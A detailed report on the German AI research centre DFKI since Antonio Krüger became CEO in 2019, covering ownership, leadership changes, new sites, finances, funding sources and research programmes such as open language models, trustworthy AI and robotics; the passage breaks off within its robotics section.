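# DFKI under Antonio Krüger: expansion and strategy since 2019

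## How DFKI is run and how Krüger became its CEO

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, or DFKI) is a non-profit company that does research on artificial intelligence and passes the results on to industry. It was founded in 1988 and is based in Kaiserslautern, in south-west Germany. It also has sites in Saarbrücken, Bremen and Lower Saxony, and smaller locations elsewhere. In November 2022 it reported a staff of about 1,460 (DFKI, 2022). Antonio Krüger, a professor of computer science at Saarland University, has led the company since November 2019.

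### Owners and governing bodies

DFKI is a GmbH, the German form of limited company. On 4 July 1988 it signed a framework contract with the federal government and the states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland, while its shareholders signed a contract among themselves. In November DFKI signed an agreement with the universities of Kaiserslautern and Saarbrücken on joint research, shared staff and the use of each other's facilities. Most heads of DFKI's research departments still hold a university chair.

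*Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2021 bis zum 31.12.2021* (2023), DFKI's audited accounts for 2021, is the fullest source on the company's ownership. The share capital is €2.08 million, divided into 40 shares of €52,000. At the end of 2021, 33 outside shareholders held one share each, or 2.5% of the capital, and DFKI held the remaining seven. Most of the 33 were companies, including BMW, Bosch, SAP, Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom. DFKI counted only three as public bodies: the universities of Kaiserslautern, Bremen and Saarland. Neither the federal government nor any state owns a share.

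Five American companies together held 12.5% of DFKI's capital. Google and Intel held their shares directly, Microsoft and the tractor maker Deere held theirs through German subsidiaries, and NVIDIA used a British Virgin Islands company, VC Worldwide. Intel had joined in December 2009, according to DFKI (2009). NVIDIA joined five months after Krüger took over, as DFKI announced in *Accelerating AI Together* (2020).

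The number of outside shares was again 33 at the end of 2025, according to DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, which does not name the shareholders. The supervisory board gives a fair idea of who they are, because every shareholder may send a member. In August 2026 DFKI listed 38 members, six from ministries and 32 from companies, universities and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied research organisation. Deutsche Börse, the stock exchange operator, owned a share in 2021 and chose to leave its seat empty. If it still owns the share, adding it to the 32 gives 33. All five US groups had a member on the board. The industrial services firm Bilfinger, which gave notice on its share in December 2021, had none, and the Technical University of Darmstadt had gained one. The list of shareholders remains an inference, because a seat does not prove ownership of a share.

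The six ministry seats on the board make DFKI a public-private partnership in practice. The federal research ministry (BMFTR) and the host states may send members without owning any of DFKI, and in 2026 Rhineland-Palatinate, Saarland, Bremen, Lower Saxony and Hesse all did. The board appoints the CEO and supervises the management. In 2021 it held two ordinary meetings, a smaller executive committee met in between, and board members were unpaid. A separate scientific advisory board assesses the research projects.

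Two managing directors run the company. Krüger chairs the management and is responsible for science and technology, and Helmut Ditzer is responsible for finance and administration. The German parliament's register of lobbyists listed both in these posts in June 2026 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026).

Each of the four sites also has an executive director. DFKI's website names Andreas Dengel for Kaiserslautern, Philipp Slusallek for Saarbrücken, Frank Kirchner for Bremen and Joachim Hertzberg for Lower Saxony, but the page is undated, so these names are less certain for late 2026 than those of the two managing directors. The June 2026 register lists Dengel, Slusallek and Kirchner among the seven people who represent DFKI's interests in Berlin, without mentioning their site posts. It does not list Hertzberg. His site post is the only one that is clearly newer than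 Krüger's appointment, since Lower Saxony was still a temporary laboratory at the end of 2021 and became a permanent site in 2022.

### Project funding and institutional funding

German research organisations receive public money in two main ways. Institutional funding supports an organisation as a whole, year after year, as it does the Max Planck Society. Project funding pays for a specific piece of research for a limited time, after which the organisation has to win a new grant.

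DFKI states in its Lobbyregister entry that it has no institutional base funding and that its existence and growth depend on winning projects. In its 2021 accounts, it likewise reported that it financed itself exclusively from public and private projects and that it belonged to none of the national research organisations.

Many public grants cover only part of a project's cost, and DFKI has to find the rest, partly from what it earns on contracts with companies. In 2021 it used €8.8 million of its own reserves to cover these shortfalls.

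Federal funding also restricts what DFKI can pay its staff. German budget rules forbid organisations that depend mainly on federal grants to treat their staff better than comparable federal employees. After a critical report by the federal audit office in May 2017, the research ministry and then the economics ministry imposed a moratorium on funding. They lifted it provisionally in early 2018, on condition that DFKI prove by the end of November that it followed the rule. DFKI, which has its own pay agreement, built a database comparing every employment contract with the public-sector scale. The ministry did not begin its own check until January 2021, so the matter was still open when Krüger took office. According to DFKI, the ministry found that it had followed the rule, but management still complained in the 2021 accounts that the rule made it hard to recruit and keep good people.

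So the statement about institutional funding is formally correct, but some of DFKI's project funding is closer to institutional funding than the word "project" suggests. In October 2021 the federal research ministry and seven host states signed a memorandum in which the ministry held out the prospect of €11 million a year and the states planned to raise another €11 million between them, provided that DFKI passed regular evaluations. The register entry for 2025 lists similar funding. Lower Saxony, for example, gave about €5.4 million on the basis of a "project application", and the stated purpose was to support AI research in Oldenburg and Osnabrück, which describes a location more than a piece of research. DFKI still has to apply for this money and could lose it after a bad evaluation.

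### The change of CEO in 2019

Wolfgang Wahlster, who had pushed for the founding of DFKI in the 1980s, led it for 22 years. He retired from his chair at Saarland University at the end of 2018 and stepped down as CEO on 1 February 2019. Jana Koehler succeeded him in both posts. According to DFKI (2019), her appointment followed an international call and a process that had started in 2017.

Koehler had worked at DFKI as a research assistant from 1990 to 1996. She had since worked at IBM's research laboratory in Switzerland and at the lift manufacturer Schindler, and had co-written BPMN 2.0, a widely used standard for diagramming business processes. She came to Saarbrücken from a professorship in Lucerne. Wahlster stayed on as an adviser to the management.

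Koehler was CEO for nine months. On 7 November 2019 the supervisory board met in Berlin, and DFKI (2019) announced that she and the board had agreed to end her appointment. She would lead a new research department in Saarbrücken called Algorithmic Business and Production. The board named Krüger as her successor at the same meeting.

Koehler's reason was that the job left "clearly too little time for my scientific focus". She added that the first months had already brought very good results. Hans Aukes, the outgoing chairman of the board, thanked her and said he was glad to have recruited an internal candidate with an excellent reputation in Germany and abroad. DFKI presented the arrangement as benefiting both sides, with a more industry-oriented research department and a reorganized management.

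No independent press report has come to light that confirms or contradicts this official account, and "mutual agreement" could describe either a friendly departure or a forced one. Lack of time for research is a believable reason, since the job came with a university chair, but Krüger has combined the same job with a chair and a research department for seven years. DFKI did not explain why the problem had not come up during a search that lasted more than a year, and its announcement of Krüger does not mention a new search. Neither Koehler nor her department appears in DFKI's later published list of department heads.

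The board replaced its chairman on the same day. Aukes left after thirteen years (DFKI, 2019), and Gabriël Clemens took his place.

### Krüger's research

Krüger's field is human-machine interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Born in 1967, he studied computer science and economics at Saarland University and completed his doctorate there in 1999, within a graduate programme on cognitive science. He stayed as a researcher until 2004. He then became professor of geoinformatics (computing with geographical data) in Münster and ran the institute there from 2006, according to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Antonio Krüger*.

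His main subject has been what he calls spatial assistance systems. These programs, often on mobile devices, offer help based on a person's location. The work draws on user modelling, which builds up a description of what a particular user wants or already knows, and on ubiquitous computing, which puts small computers into everyday objects and rooms.

Krüger came to specialise in retail at DFKI. In 2009 he returned to Saarbrücken to a chair endowed by the retailer Globus and took charge of DFKI's Innovative Retail Laboratory. According to his CV, he left the laboratory in 2018, but DFKI still described him as its director when it announced his appointment as CEO in November 2019. He also set up the university's degree programme in media informatics and co-founded Eyeled, a Saarbrücken company that develops mobile information systems.

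While serving as CEO, Krüger remains head of DFKI's Cognitive Assistants department and a professor at Saarland University, according to his official DFKI biography, *Antonio Krüger*. His CV lists him as head of the department since 2019.

### Appointments since 2019

Helmut Ditzer became chief financial officer in May 2021. According to DFKI (2021), he has a degree in business administration and had been head of controlling at Swiss Post Solutions for more than twelve years. His background in planning and in tracking project costs suits a company funded by hundreds of separate grants and contracts.

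He arrived during an investigation. Internal auditors had noticed irregularities in DFKI's building projects and, with outside experts, identified a suspected breach of rules in a former chief financial officer's area of responsibility. The supervisory board set up a panel to investigate, at first with members from Deutsche Telekom, Cerence and Google. Clemens stayed out of the discussions as a precaution because the case involved a company partly owned by his employer, the energy supplier VSE. In December 2021 the shareholders voted to pursue civil claims.

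DFKI then sued a former chief financial officer in the regional court in Kaiserslautern, alleging a breach of the commercial duty of care, according to its announcement, *Damage compensation claim filed against a former Chief Financial Officer*. This is DFKI's account and does not establish wrongdoing. In its 2021 accounts, DFKI warned that it might have to repay a substantial amount of past grants, but it rated the probability as very low and set no money aside. It also created a separate compliance department and tightened its rules on signing authority.

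The supervisory board has had three new chairs since 2019, each for a three-year term. Each chair has come from a company and each deputy from a state government.

| Elected | Chair | Employer when elected | Deputy chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2019 | Gabriël Clemens | VSE | Susanne Reichrath, Saarland (in post since 2013) |
| 3 November 2022 | Ferri Abolhassan | Deutsche Telekom | Elena Yorgova-Ramanauskas, Saarland |
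| 20 November 2025 | Oscar-Werner Reif | Sartorius | Lutz Rumkorf, Rhineland-Palatinate |

Clemens is an electrical engineer who had spent his career in power networks, and VSE was working with DFKI on AI for the electricity grid. His term covered the pandemic, the federal ministry's evaluation of DFKI and a period of rapid growth. In spring 2022 he moved to VSE's parent company E.ON to run its hydrogen business, but he stayed on DFKI's board until his term ended.

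Abolhassan brought experience of much larger organisations. Like Krüger, he studied computer science in Saarbrücken. He held senior posts at SAP and at Telekom's IT subsidiary T-Systems before taking over a Telekom service division with about 33,000 employees. In DFKI's announcement of his election, he said his main aim was to get research results into industry faster. Three years later, Krüger credited him with sharpening what DFKI offers to German companies, but this was a farewell tribute in a press release and should not count as an assessment.

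Reif is chief technology officer and head of corporate research at Sartorius, which supplies equipment to laboratories and drug makers. He had sat on the board since September 2020. Sartorius has run a joint AI laboratory with DFKI in Kaiserslautern since 2019, and according to DFKI (2025) the company uses the results to develop its products. Abolhassan and Yorgova-Ramanauskas did not stand again but kept their ordinary seats. Reif and Rumkorf were still chair and deputy in August 2026, and their terms run until November 2028.

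## New sites and what the accounts show

DFKI has three kinds of location: permanent sites; laboratories, which rank below sites and often start with a few years of state funding and an evaluation at the end; and branch offices, which are smaller still. DFKI's press release *More space for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), issued six months after Krüger became CEO, lists sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken and Bremen, a laboratory in Lower Saxony, a project office in Berlin and branch offices in St. Wendel and Trier.

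By February 2024, DFKI's entry in the Lobbyregister listed Lower Saxony as a site and Berlin, Darmstadt and Lübeck as laboratories. Trier was still listed as a branch office, but St. Wendel was no longer listed. DFKI had 27 research departments at the time. Krüger started some of this expansion, and the rest was already under way when he took over.

### Lower Saxony

DFKI's move into Lower Saxony began in 2011, eight years before Krüger's appointment, when its Bremen site opened a branch office at the University of Osnabrück. The office received almost €1.9 million from the "Niedersächsisches Vorab", a programme through which the Volkswagen Foundation funds research in the state. In early 2019 DFKI set up a laboratory with offices in Osnabrück and Oldenburg, under an agreement with the state and the universities of both cities. The same programme provided more than €17.5 million for the five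 years to March 2024, according to DFKI (2022).

Krüger's management had to complete the laboratory and get it through its evaluation. DFKI's *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2020 bis zum 31.12.2020*, the audited accounts for his first full year, records that a fourth department, Daniel Sonntag's Interactive Machine Learning in Oldenburg, joined in October 2020. The other three were Oliver Zielinski's Marine Perception, also in Oldenburg, and two in Osnabrück, Joachim Hertzberg's Plan-Based Robot Control and Oliver Thomas's Smart Enterprise Engineering.

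In May 2022 the supervisory board voted, with no votes against, to make the laboratory a site from 1 July. The laboratory's funding period still had almost two years left. Krüger said that the board and the state government had evaluated the laboratory in depth. Both had an interest in its success, so their evaluation carries less weight than an outside one would. On 1 July 2026 Osnabrück gained another department, Intelligent Markets, under Friedemann Kammler, according to DFKI's *Press Releases*.

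### Trier, Lübeck and Darmstadt

DFKI began setting up its Trier branch office on the university campus on 16 March 2020, only four months after Krüger's appointment, so the planning probably started before he was appointed. Two Trier professors, Ralph Bergmann and Ingo Timm, brought in research on systems that learn from experience and on social simulation. Their groups at first belonged to Andreas Dengel's department in Kaiserslautern.

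Lübeck and Darmstadt are more clearly Krüger's additions, since the talks about both took place in 2020, according to the accounts for that year. The Lübeck branch office opened at the university on 1 January 2021 with three research areas. After what DFKI described as personnel changes and a structural reorientation, the branch had two departments. Heinz Handels leads the department for medical images and signals, and Marcin Grzegorzek leads the one for assistive health technologies.

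The supervisory board nevertheless decided in November 2023 to turn the branch office into a laboratory, and Schleswig-Holstein promised almost €5 million over three years from early 2024. New premises in the Lübeck Technology Center opened on 23 January 2026. DFKI's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes the laboratory as permanent and names two recently affiliated professors, Claudia Schmidtke and Thomas Eisenbarth. The state's grant runs out around the beginning of 2027, so whether the laboratory is permanent depends on a new decision by the state government in Kiel.

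DFKI and the state of Hesse signed a letter of intent for a laboratory in Darmstadt at the end of 2021, and the laboratory followed in June 2022. Jan Peters, Kristian Kersting and Carsten Binnig each head a department there. All three are professors at the Technical University of Darmstadt and co-founders of hessian.AI, the state's AI centre. Hesse planned to contribute €6 million over three years and had approved the first €2 million, according to TU Darmstadt's *Strengthening basic AI research* (2022).

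The laboratory has since become a permanent location. TU Darmstadt's *One year of DFKI in Darmstadt* (2026) reports on the first anniversary of that change in February 2026, so the change happened around the start of 2025. Darmstadt now appears to be DFKI's fifth site, although Peters's title there is spokesperson, while the four older sites have executive directors.

### Berlin and Bremen

DFKI's Berlin project office became a laboratory sometime between May 2020 and July 2022. This was mostly a change of title, because DFKI already had a large group in the city. At the end of 2020, Saarbrücken had 32% of the staff, Kaiserslautern 30%, Bremen 17%, Berlin 13% and Lower Saxony 7%.

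DFKI began building an extension of about 4,500 square metres in Bremen on 4 May 2020 and completed it in 2021. The extension contains workshops, offices and a 17-metre-high hall with an artificial moon crater for testing robots. When it formally opened, 163 employees worked at the site, along with about 80 student assistants, temporary staff and visiting researchers, according to DFKI's *Cutting-edge AI research out of Bremen continues to grow*. When work began, DFKI already described the extension as the second of three construction phases, so Krüger probably inherited the plan.

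The project cost about €13 million. DFKI said in its press releases that a third came from the European Regional Development Fund and two thirds from its own resources. The 2020 accounts specify that DFKI financed the building work with bank loans. It also used bank loans for a €7.2 million extension in Kaiserslautern, which it took over from the builders in October 2020. DFKI's bank debt rose from €7.3 million at the end of 2019 to €17.9 million at the end of 2021. It has fallen every year since, to €11.6 million at the end of 2025.

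### Staff and financial volume

At the end of 2020, DFKI had 676 employees and 451 part-time student assistants. The roughly 1,460 people it counted in November 2022 almost certainly include student assistants, since otherwise the number of regular employees would have more than doubled in two years. Staff costs rose by a third over the same period, which fits an increase from 1,127 people to 1,460.

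No later headcount has come to light. Staff costs are the best substitute, and they kept rising until 2024, when they reached €75.5 million.

In its press releases, DFKI reports its size in euros as "financial volume", which it put at €56.6 million for 2019 and estimated at €82.8 million for 2022. Its 2021 figure of €76.3 million nearly matches the "business volume" of €76.4 million in that year's accounts, so the two terms probably mean the same thing. DFKI calculates business volume by spreading each project's value over its duration and adding up the portions that fall in a given year.

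Total output is a different measure. It consists of revenue plus or minus the change in the value of unfinished projects, with a small addition in some years for work on DFKI's own assets. DFKI's accounts for 2021 show that business volume rose by €11.8 million that year, while total output fell by €2.1 million. The choice of measure also affects how fast DFKI seems to have grown. From 2019 to 2022, financial volume rose by 46% and total output by 31%. The difference between the €82.8 million for 2022 and the €93.8 million of total output for 2025 therefore does not measure growth.

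### The 2025 accounts

The table below gives the main figures in millions of euros. Those for 2022 and 2023 are from DFKI's *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2023*, and those for 2024 and 2025 are from the accounts DFKI published in 2026.

| Year | Revenue | Change in unfinished work | Total output | Staff costs | Surplus or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 35.8 | +23.5 | 59.4 | 42.0 | +1.54 |
| 2020 | 52.9 | +20.4 | 73.4 | 46.5 | +4.66 |
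| 2021 | 67.1 | +4.0 | 71.3 | 52.2 | +1.65 |
| 2022 | 45.0 | +32.8 | 78.0 | 61.6 | +1.03 |
| 2023 | 55.7 | +33.4 | 89.4 | 68.8 | +0.59 |
| 2024 | 88.2 | +8.0 | 96.2 | 75.5 | −0.33 |
| 2025 | 119.6 | −25.8 | 93.8 | 72.1 | +0.05 |

The change in unfinished work for 2022 needs some caution, because the year-end balance sheets show a rise of only about €12 million.

Revenue grew by 36% in 2025, but the amount of work DFKI did not necessarily grow as much, because research projects usually last several years and DFKI generally records the revenue when a project ends. For example, if a three-year project costs €1 million a year, DFKI records no revenue in the first two years, and the value of its unfinished work grows by €1 million each year. In the third year it records €3 million of revenue and removes the €2 million of unfinished work. Total output, which is revenue plus the change in unfinished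 work, is €1 million in every year.

In 2025 DFKI closed many projects of this kind. The value of its unfinished work fell from €155.0 million to €129.1 million, and total output fell by 2.5%, the first fall since 2021. Total output was still 58% higher than in 2019, before adjusting for inflation.

Staff costs fell by €3.4 million, or 4.5%. Without this saving, DFKI would have made a loss of more than €3 million. Other operating income rose by €1.6 million, while spending on outside services rose by €1.2 million. A one-off tax credit of about €0.4 million reduced the 2024 loss, so the underlying improvement was somewhat greater than the difference between the two results.

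DFKI is weaker on cash, which fell from €13.9 million at the end of 2024 to €6.4 million a year later. It owed €4.2 million of that to partners in EU projects, and its staff costs average about €6 million a month. Advance payments from funders and clients for work still to be done fell by a similar amount, from €15.5 million to €7.5 million. DFKI also no longer has the €10 million it put into bond funds in 2020. These are year-end figures, and cash can change considerably within a few weeks when grants arrive. Equity was stable at €30.7 million, but much of DFKI's wealth is in buildings, which it cannot use to pay salaries.

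DFKI published its 2025 figures without a management report to explain them. The fall in staff costs suggests fewer employees or fewer working hours, since pay rarely goes down. The most likely cause is a decline in federal grants.

### Who pays

The table combines the larger public grants in DFKI's Lobbyregister entries for 2023, 2024 and 2025, again in millions of euros.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
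|---|---|---|---|
| Federal research ministry | 28.7 | 26.8 | 25.5 |
| Federal economics ministry | 19.0 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| European Commission | 10.1 | 9.8 | 8.6 |
| Lower Saxony | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Saarland | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Bremen | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Hesse | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Schleswig-Holstein | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All listed public grants | 78 | 73 | 71 |

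The economics ministry's grants fell by more than half in two years. Total funding from the federal ministries fell from about €54.9 million in 2023 to €43.0 million in 2025, and EU funding also fell. These declines began before total output started to fall, which is plausible because DFKI's projects run for several years.

The host states offset part of the loss. Six of them gave about €17.8 million in 2025, compared with €13.2 million in the Lobbyregister entry for 2024 and €11.0 million in 2023. Lower Saxony, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, where DFKI has gained a site or laboratory since 2019, provided about half of the 2025 total. Most of that year's increase came from the two founding states, Saarland and Rhineland-Palatinate, which each more than doubled their grants and together added €3.9 million. DFKI's *Successful evaluation* (2022) announced an agreement to fund the centre's development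 with up to €22 million a year, which may partly explain the larger grants.

The state of Berlin is not among the funders in any of the three years, although DFKI has a laboratory there. Projects in Berlin must therefore rely on federal, European or private money.

Companies pay for a much smaller part of DFKI's work than its list of shareholders might suggest. Income from industry fell from €11.6 million in 2019 to €8.9 million in 2020, or from 20% of business volume to 14%, and DFKI blamed the pandemic. The public grants for 2025 equal about three quarters of that year's total output, which leaves limited room for industry income. The comparison is rough, because DFKI may receive a grant in one year and do the work in another. Donations are small, and the largest in the Lobbyregister entry for 2025 was about €0.3 million from Intel.

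### The case for and against more locations

In DFKI's 2020 accounts, management warned that integrating new locations was an organisational challenge that could endanger the company's ability to cover its costs. New research groups had to fit into DFKI's existing software and procedures, and activities abroad or in new subsidiaries could bring start-up costs and bottlenecks. Management promised to assess each opportunity step by step and to take more outside advice.

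The same document gives the reasons for expanding. Lübeck offered expertise in medical technology and, with the ventilator manufacturer Dräger nearby, the prospect of larger industrial projects. Darmstadt offered three well-known machine learning researchers. Management also expected the new locations to stabilise DFKI politically, scientifically and economically over the next decade. The political benefit is that a state with a DFKI laboratory has a reason to defend DFKI's funding.

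DFKI does not publish accounts for individual locations, so it is hard to tell whether the new ones pay for themselves. The cost of premises doubled from €2.0 million in 2020 to €4.0 million in 2025, while total output grew by 28%. Depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment, rose from €2.8 million to €6.3 million. Much of this may come from the extensions in Bremen and Kaiserslautern. Administration's share of staff fell from 20.4% in 2018 to 18.7% in 2020, but this was before Lübeck and Darmstadt opened.

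Small locations also depend on a few people, as the reorganisation in Lübeck showed, and on a single state government. State grants are tied to locations, so DFKI cannot simply use Saarland's larger grant to make up for Hesse's cut of about €0.6 million in 2025.

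## Research priorities since the 2022 evaluation

The October 2021 funding plan depended on evaluations, and DFKI went through one in 2022. The federal research ministry appointed an international commission to review the research departments and their results from the previous seven years. On 18 May the reviewers spent a day at the Saarbrücken site, where more than 100 researchers gave talks, presented posters and demonstrated AI systems. DFKI announced the positive result on 15 December 2022. More than half of the seven years fell before Krüger's appointment, so the review also covered much of the work done under Wahlster.

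The result confirmed the funding plan for the next seven years, which provides up to €22 million a year, or €154 million in total, half from the ministry and half from the host states. A full year's funding would equal more than a quarter of DFKI's total output in 2022. The money is for specific projects in application-oriented basic research, but DFKI also said it would use the funding for research lines beyond the projects it wins in competition, so the grants give management some room to set its own priorities. It is unclear how much of the maximum DFKI receives, because the Lobbyregister entry for 2025 does not separate this money from the ministry's other grants.

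Mario Brandenburg, then a parliamentary state secretary at the ministry, said the evaluation had confirmed DFKI's great potential for expansion and contained 13 recommendations. He also said DFKI would carry out a strategy process in the following months to strengthen its research and its transfer of results to industry. The recommendations do not appear to have been published, and DFKI's announcement does not name the reviewers, so the only accounts of the evaluation's findings come from DFKI and the ministry that funds it.

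### Research lines and innovation fields

Of its research lines for the next seven years, DFKI gave most prominence to hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, AI, which combines machine learning with explicit rules. Neural networks can learn from examples without hand-written rules, but their reasons are harder to inspect than those of a rule-based system, which can show each step. DFKI wanted combined systems that could explain their own results.

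The other lines of research included new computing architectures for AI, systems that run for long periods on few resources, human-robot interaction, wearable AI and AI "companions". All of them came under human-centric AI, which for DFKI means systems that extend human abilities without replacing them. The companions were close to Krüger's own research. In *The AI companion*, a Diplomatisches Magazin interview from when the European Parliament was debating the AI Act, he described companions that help in an emergency room, in a shop or on a climbing wall, and said that the final decision remains with the human.

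DFKI's list did not mention large language models. ChatGPT had come out only two weeks before the announcement, and DFKI had presented its plans to the reviewers in May.

In March 2025 DFKI announced what it called a new core research strategy, with three "innovation fields". Krüger, Philipp Slusallek and Frederic Stahl set them out in DFKI's *Twinned AI, Trusted AI, and Sustainable AI*.

- **Twinned AI** takes its name from the digital twin, a virtual model of a real object or place. A robot's virtual copy can already draw on a language model's knowledge and act inside such a model. DFKI wants to add live data from the real surroundings, and a way for the robot to reconcile what the language model contains with what its sensors detect. The intended uses are care work, help in the home and factories that can switch between products.
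- **Trusted AI** means turning qualities such as reliability, fairness and transparency into clear test criteria, and then building systems that meet them.
- **Sustainable AI** covers both the use of AI for environmental goals and the resources that AI itself consumes. DFKI is developing tools to measure its energy use and emissions.

The definitions are fairly loose. DFKI (2025) described Twinned AI for a trade fair in the same month as closing the gap between human intuition and machine precision, and did not mention language models.

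It is uncertain whether the three fields came out of the strategy process promised in 2022. The 2025 announcement came 27 months after the evaluation result and mentions neither the evaluation nor the process. The fields do overlap with the 2022 list, which included trustworthy AI, resource-efficient systems and human-robot interaction. Krüger had also called green AI "the top topic" in April 2024, according to DFKI (2024). The main addition was the use of language models in robotics. Neuro-symbolic AI, which was prominent in 2022, did not get its own field.

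A year later, DFKI's *AI as a Transformer* (2026) gave a different list of "strategic innovation fields": Trusted AI, Health AI and Space AI. This was again a trade fair announcement, so DFKI may have picked themes for the audience without dropping the other two fields. In August 2026 Krüger promoted "hybrid, neuro-explicit AI", essentially the neuro-symbolic line of 2022, in DFKI's magazine issue *How AI orients to the real world*. Trustworthy AI is the only theme that appears in all these documents, and the projects are a better guide to what has changed.

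### Language models

DFKI has taken part in three German projects to build open language models. In the table, parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on.

| Project | Model | Parameters | Training text | DFKI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-X | Teuken-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion tokens | One of at least ten partners |
| Occiglot | Occiglot-7B-DE-EN | 7 billion | 114 billion tokens, added to an existing model | Co-founder |
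| Soofi | Soofi S | 30 billion | 27 trillion tokens | One of eight partners |

DFKI was working on large language models before the evaluation, as a partner in the OpenGPT-X project. The project ran from January 2022 to March 2025 with funding from the federal economics ministry, according to OpenGPT-X. Fraunhofer led it, and Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* lists DFKI among the partners, alongside the broadcaster WDR and companies such as Aleph Alpha.

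DFKI had a larger part in Occiglot, which it announced in April 2024 together with hessian.AI. Occiglot's *Mission Statement* credits DFKI with making much of the project's conception possible. Two DFKI departments supported the work: Kristian Kersting's in Darmstadt and Speech and Language Technology in Berlin. The researchers continued training Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, on text in the languages they wanted it to handle better. Occiglot reports that the German-English version was also trained on computer code. This approach is far cheaper than training a new model, but the result still depends on Mistral's original choices. The first release included ten models for the five largest European languages. The researchers planned to combine specialised models for different languages later.

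Soofi is the most ambitious of the three. Its partners set out to build a model with 100 billion parameters and received €20 million from the economics ministry for the period to July 2026, according to heise online's *Soofi*. In June 2026 they presented Soofi S, which has 30 billion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised subnetworks and uses only a few at a time. About 3 billion parameters are active for any given input, which keeps running costs low.

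TU Darmstadt's *AI for Europe* reports that Soofi S is among the best open models of its size in English and leads its comparison group in German. Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi S 30B-A3B* adds that it matches much larger international models and beats all earlier "sovereign" European ones. Both institutions belong to the consortium. Even by their account, the achievement is narrower than Krüger claimed in DFKI's *Soofi announces model for industrial AI in Europe*, where he said that "Europe holds the keys to the next generation of AI technologies". He also said DFKI was contributing its expertise, which leaves its share of the work unclear.

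DFKI also studies how to use existing models. One problem is that languages such as Welsh and Telugu have little digital text from which a model could learn. Tatiana Anikina of DFKI, with colleagues from Brno and Bratislava, tested whether language models could write the missing training examples themselves. The team worked in four steps:

1. They chose four open models of different sizes and eleven languages, including English and German for comparison.
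2. They had the models write examples for three tasks: recognising what a user wants, sorting text by topic and telling positive opinions from negative ones.
3. They trained new models on these artificial examples.
4. They compared the new models with others that had learned from examples labelled by people.

The best method was to show the language model real examples in the target language, then have it check its own output and discard faulty items. On the first task, the new models almost matched those trained on human-labelled data. Larger gaps remained for the languages with the least text. Good instructions could partly make up for a smaller model, which is useful for researchers who cannot afford the largest ones. DFKI gives no scores in its summary, so it is hard to judge how close the new models came on the first task.

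In a second project, Bespoke OLAP, Carsten Binnig and three colleagues had a commercial language model, such as Claude or GPT, write a small C++ database for one fixed set of questions. Ordinary database software has to handle any question about any data, and this flexibility makes it slower. Many companies, however, ask the same few types of question every night. An automatic system checks the program for errors, measures its speed and sends the results back to the model, which tries again. On TPC-H, a standard database test, the finished programs ran 10 to 60 times faster than established systems such as DuckDB and ClickHouse.

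Part of this advantage comes from the comparison itself, because the new program does not have to handle any other type of question. A company whose questions change would need a new program. The work is not purely a DFKI result, since DFKI credits it to a team at TU Darmstadt, where Binnig, who heads a DFKI department, is also a professor. The work also fits awkwardly with the principle of extending human abilities without replacing them, because the loop runs without human intervention and DFKI expects AI to take over the role of "chief architect" in software.

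### Trustworthy AI

DFKI's main initiative in this field is CERTAIN, the Centre for European Research in Trusted AI, which started in Saarbrücken in September 2023. DFKI's *CERTAIN* describes the goal as technology that guarantees an AI system does exactly what its designers intended. According to CERTAIN (2025), such guarantees should be part of the design, whereas the usual approach is to test a finished system. Tests can cover only a limited number of situations, while a mathematical guarantee covers every situation that meets its assumptions. In June 2025, scientifically sound certification and testing procedures were still an objective.

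CERTAIN is small relative to its aim. In late 2024 its website listed 14 people, two of them associated scientists. The list does not cover everyone who contributes, since CERTAIN's partners on the campus include Fraunhofer, the Max Planck Society and Saarland University. Its founding director, Slusallek, also runs the Saarbrücken site.

DFKI does more practical work in MISSION KI, a project to develop common tests for AI with partners such as the inspection body TÜV. DFKI's *Trustworthy AI* says the methods will be tried on five medical applications. DFKI is developing these applications with partners, so it is helping to develop both the tests and the systems being tested. That is reasonable at the trial stage, but real certification would need more separation between the people who develop the tests and those who develop the systems.

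In Darmstadt, Kersting's department studies how to stop AI models from behaving in unwanted ways or producing harmful output. According to DFKI, it has also built a pilot crisis-management system that uses a description of a crisis to predict how the parties involved might behave. In early 2025, DFKI (2025) reported that one language model's answers to safety-critical questions varied greatly with the language of the question. A model that passes a safety test in English may therefore still give dangerous answers in German.

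At ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, Sebastian Vollmer's team at DFKI showed how someone could manipulate the explanations of an AI model's predictions without falsifying anything. The team calls this "X-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers repeat statistical analyses until they get a result they like. The finding matters because many people treat explainable AI, which shows what a model's predictions are based on, as a condition for trusting the model.

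Suppose a bank wants to show that a customer's postcode hardly affects its lending decisions. It uses AutoML, software that automatically tries many ways of preparing data and building models. The search produces many models that predict loan defaults about equally well. Some rely heavily on the postcode, while others rely on income or past debts. The bank publishes a model from the second group. Its explanation is correct for that model, but readers can't tell from it that many equally good models have different explanations.

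The team recommends publishing a chart of the whole range of explanations and full documentation of the search. A certification inspector who sees only the finished model could miss the problem. DFKI's definition of Trusted AI includes transparency, so the result also applies to its own products.

### Robotics, industry, health and farming

DFKI has continued most of its older research subjects, often adding newer models. Robotics is still centred on Bremen, where researchers build underwater vehicles, space rovers, walking robots and exoskeletons. In ActGPT, which the federal research ministry funds, the Bremen researchers are trying to connect language models to robots safely. A language model that controlled a robot's motors directly could command physically impossible movements, so the researchers put an extra layer between the model and the motors.

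A user might tell the robot to move an object to a certain place. The language model identifies the goal, the conditions and the relevant features of the robot and its surroundings. Software translates this description into a formal language and then into an optimal control problem, a mathematical statement of the goal, the quantities to minimize and the physical limits. Established mathematical methods then determine whether the robot can carry out the task and calculate the movement.

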